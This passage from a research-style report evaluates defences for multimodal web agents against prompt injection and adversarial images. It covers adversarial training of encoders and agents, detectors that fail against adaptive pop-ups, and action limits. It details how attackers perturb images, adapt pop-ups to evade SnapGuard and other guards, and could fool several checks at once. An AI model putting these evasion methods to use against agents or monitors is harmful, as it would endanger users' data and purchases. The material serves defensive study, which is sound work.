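Without captions, GPT-4V's task success rate fell by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4o's fell by only one. The comparison slightly disadvantages GPT-4V, because Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that it had completed with a captioner. Removing the captioner still looks like the best trade-off for GPT-4o, because it barely reduced task success and the CLIP attack on the remaining agent succeeded in only 10% of tasks. Builders of agents with strong main models therefore had a security reason to drop the captioner as well as a practical one.

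### Giving captions less authority

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source. The model learns to follow the developer and the user, and to treat text from web pages or other components as information that can't change the task. Wu and colleagues recommend giving the lowest priority to components that an attacker can easily corrupt, such as an open captioner.

This adds no calls when the agent runs, but the builder has to mark which text came from where.

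The evidence from 2024 agents is indirect. The captioner attack succeeded 31% of the time against GPT-4o and 67% against GPT-4V. Wu and colleagues only guess that instruction ranking explains this difference, and it probably can't explain all of it. If about 55% of the tasks involved a false fact, GPT-4o's greater resistance to orders accounts for about 21 of the 36 percentage points. The other 15 come from its greater resistance to false facts, which ranking instructions wouldn't obviously improve.

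GPT-4o also differed from GPT-4V in other ways, including how well it could work without captions. A fairer test would compare two versions of the same model that differ only in this training.

### Hardening the image encoder

*Adversarial training* teaches a model to give the right answer even when an image contains an attack. A program first searches for the change to each training image that does the most damage, and the training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce that damage:

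min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y)], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbols x, δ and ε mean the same as in the captioner attack. The model's weights are θ, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss, which rises as the correct answer becomes less likely. E is the average over the training examples. The inner part of the formula represents the attack, and the outer part represents the defence.

In June 2026, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* compared versions of LLaVA with different image encoders. The table gives average scores on captioning and on questions about images, with and without the study's strongest attack, which could change each colour value by up to 8 levels. The caption score, CIDEr, measures similarity to descriptions written by people and is not a percentage.

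| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100 | 1 | 55% | 0% |
| CLIP hardened afterwards (FARE) | 88 | 13 | 49% | 14% |
| Encoder trained on attacked images and text at large scale | 96 | 42 | 52% | 26% |
| The large-scale encoder, with further adversarial training of LLaVA | 92 | 44 | 49% | 30% |

Large-scale training gave much more protection than hardening CLIP afterwards, and it reduced accuracy on clean images less. Both methods reduced accuracy more when LLaVA had to read text inside images, as an agent must do to find the size on a label. Accuracy on those questions was 43% with ordinary CLIP, 39% with the large-scale encoder and 31% with FARE.

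The order of training also matters. Adversarially training a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder cut its caption score on clean images from 100 to 55, and its score under attack was still zero. A builder therefore can't protect a vulnerable captioner just by training the parts after its encoder.

The scores in the table come from attacks designed only to ruin the output. The seller wants a particular caption, so a separate test with target captions is closer to the captioner attack. In that test, the large-scale encoder suppressed the attack, while attacks on FARE largely succeeded once each colour value could change by 8 levels. However, the test used only 25 photos with three target captions each, and the captioner attack on web agents allowed changes of 16 levels, about twice the largest in this study. A simpler attack lowered the large-scale encoder's caption score from 96 to 81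 at 4 levels and to 64 at 8, so the protection would probably weaken further at 16.

A builder who can't replace the encoder can add random noise to each image before the model processes it. Attacks on ordinary encoders often depend on a precise pattern of pixels, and noise disrupts that pattern more than the content of the photo. In the same study, noise raised the similarity between the encoder's outputs for an attacked photo and its clean original from 0.53 to 0.71. It also raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about those of the hardened models, with little loss on clean photos.

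The noise still helped when the attacker knew about it and optimised the image over many noisy copies, but it failed against an attacker who had full access and adapted to the whole defence. A seller who has the captioner's weights but can't see how the agent processes images falls somewhere between these two attackers.

These tests used models that answered questions or wrote captions, not whole agents. A hardened encoder also does not protect against visible instructions in a picture or false text elsewhere on the page. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a case in which training against attacks on one input channel made a model easier to attack through another. It proposes including several channels in the training.

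### Training an agent on attacked pages

Liu and colleagues did this for web agents that read both a screenshot and the page structure. Their attacker adds code to the page, which can change both inputs at once. To find out how much each input mattered, they tested the open model Gemma 3 27B on 125 simple web tasks, with eight runs of each:

| What showed the attack | Completed without revealing data | Revealed private data |
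|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 36.9% | – |
| Page structure only | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| Screenshot only | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Both | 15.8% | 35.7% |

Adding a clean screenshot to an attacked page structure reduced the leaks by about a third, but adding a clean page structure to an attacked screenshot made almost no difference. The model still followed the fake forms and messages in the image, even though it had accurate text about the page. A reliable input is evidently not enough unless the model checks the other input against it.

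*RedTeamCUA* (2025) found that giving computer-use agents the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot made prompt injection less successful against nearly all the agents tested. The paper suggests that the models could recognise the injection more easily as text. This doesn't contradict the table, because the agents had the page structure in every row.

Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller Gemma 3 12B in three stages:

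1. It learned from successful runs by the larger model.
2. It practised taking the correct action on attacked pages. Another model, which could see the clean page too, wrote reasoning for it that stayed on the task and never mentioned the attack.
3. It played both the agent and the attacker, and learned from the results.

In the last stage, the agent earned a reward only when it completed the task without revealing data. It lost points for failing, so it couldn't do well by refusing to act. The attacker earned a reward only when the agent revealed the data.

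The trained agent faced new tasks from VisualWebArena and from MiniWob++, a collection of simpler web exercises:

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | VisualWebArena: data revealed | VisualWebArena: tasks completed | MiniWob++: data revealed | MiniWob++: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.2% | 6.2% | 18.9% | 14.0% |
| Security instructions only | 8.2% | 3.1% | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial training only | 21.4% | 10.2% | 10.8% | 25.7% |
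| Both | 7.2% | 8.2% | 4.5% | 25.0% |

Training roughly halved the leak rate in VisualWebArena. Most of the drop came in the last stage, as the rate was still 36.7% after the first two. Adding security instructions reduced the rate much further.

Liu and colleagues argue that instructions alone made the agent avoid acting, because its task completion fell from 6.2% to 3.1%. That is a difference of only three tasks out of about 100, and the instructions didn't lower completion on MiniWob++. The stronger argument for training is that the trained agent completed many more MiniWob++ tasks, with or without the instructions.

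Even the best version completed only about a tenth of the VisualWebArena tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this largely to the model's small size. They tested only attacks on private data and acknowledge that they didn't test misinformation, so their results don't show whether the training would protect an agent against a false colour or price.

The main test also used a fixed attacker. In separate tests on simpler tasks, an attacker from halfway through the training succeeded three times as often as the original one, and a later attacker specialised in getting past the trained agent. The success rate could therefore be higher than 21.4% for an attacker that has practised against this defence.

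### Detectors and limits on actions

A separate detector or guard leaves the main model unchanged. The pop-up benchmark tested several of these, first with fixed pop-ups and then with ones that an attacker revised for each defence. The attacker knew how the defence worked and could see its feedback, but didn't have its weights. Each search used at most ten tries. These are the rates at which the agent completed the attacker's final goal:

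| Defence | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adapted | Agent with page structure, fixed | Agent with page structure, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which analyses the screenshot | 24% | 78% | 16% | 81% |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 92% | 96% | 87% | 92% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the task | 61% | 88% | 70% | 74% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 37% | 70% | 91% | 95% |

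Across all the defences, adapted attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on each type of agent. Results against fixed attacks can therefore mislead. For example, nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, and plain borders in the screenshots triggered that check. An attacker could presumably avoid many alarms by changing the background but not the malicious link.

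*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* also retrained WARD-2B on the attack pages. The attack success rate fell to zero on those pages, but this result doesn't cover new pages that an attacker has adapted to the retrained detector. Retraining raised the detector's false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from about 1% to 39% for the screenshot agent and 77% for the agent with page structure.

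DeAction comes closer to limiting what a page can make the agent do, because it blocks actions that don't fit the user's task even if the page seems legitimate. It was better at stopping the agent from granting permissions than from typing a password. It raised false alarms in 5 of 60 harmless runs for the screenshot agent and 43 of 60 for the agent with page structure.

DeAction still uses a model to judge the screenshot and the action. A stricter design could set the permitted kinds of action from the user's request and prevent page content from adding others. If the user asks the agent to buy a blanket, the software could let it search and fill the basket but not post comments or send email. An instruction in a caption to leave a comment would then fail even if the main model followed it.

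Such a limit wouldn't stop the agent from buying the wrong blanket, because buying a blanket is an allowed action. Asking the user to confirm the purchase could help if the request included the seller's photo, because a person would still see a grey blanket in it. But the user would have to check every purchase, and a confirmation message that repeated only the false caption wouldn't reveal the mistake.

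### What makes a check independent?

For an attack to get past a check, it has to deceive both the main model and the check:

P(both fail) = P(main model fails) × P(check fails, given that the main model failed)

The second factor can be much higher than the check's ordinary error rate, because the same false information can mislead both the check and the main model. A check that makes few mistakes on normal pages may then fail almost every time the main model does. A useful check therefore has to differ from the main model in something the attack depends on.

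A new input helps only if the attacker hasn't altered it too, as with the evaluators of 2024. Page code can change the screenshot and the page structure together, so comparing them may reveal no conflict.

Using a model with different weights protected well against images fitted to one captioner, but gave little protection against the pop-ups. When attackers reused successful pop-ups on agents with two other open models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B, average success rates ranged from 84% to 95%. The pop-ups didn't rely on features specific to one image encoder, so the same request could also work on a second model.

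A fixed limit on actions doesn't rely on a model to judge whether a page is suspicious, so it can stop an order that every model in the agent would follow. But a defence that uses a different method still has to examine something the attacker can't easily change. Attackers got around SnapGuard's measure of page complexity, even though it worked differently from the main model's judgement.

These differences don't make a check safe against an attacker who prepares for it. Wu and colleagues argue that corrupting several separate components is much harder than corrupting one. That seems right, but a seller who knows about the consistency check could try to alter one photo to fool both the captioner and a set of CLIP encoders, so that the captioner and the main model make the same false claim. The near-zero result for the consistency check doesn't cover this attack, because it came from images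 altered to fool only the captioner.
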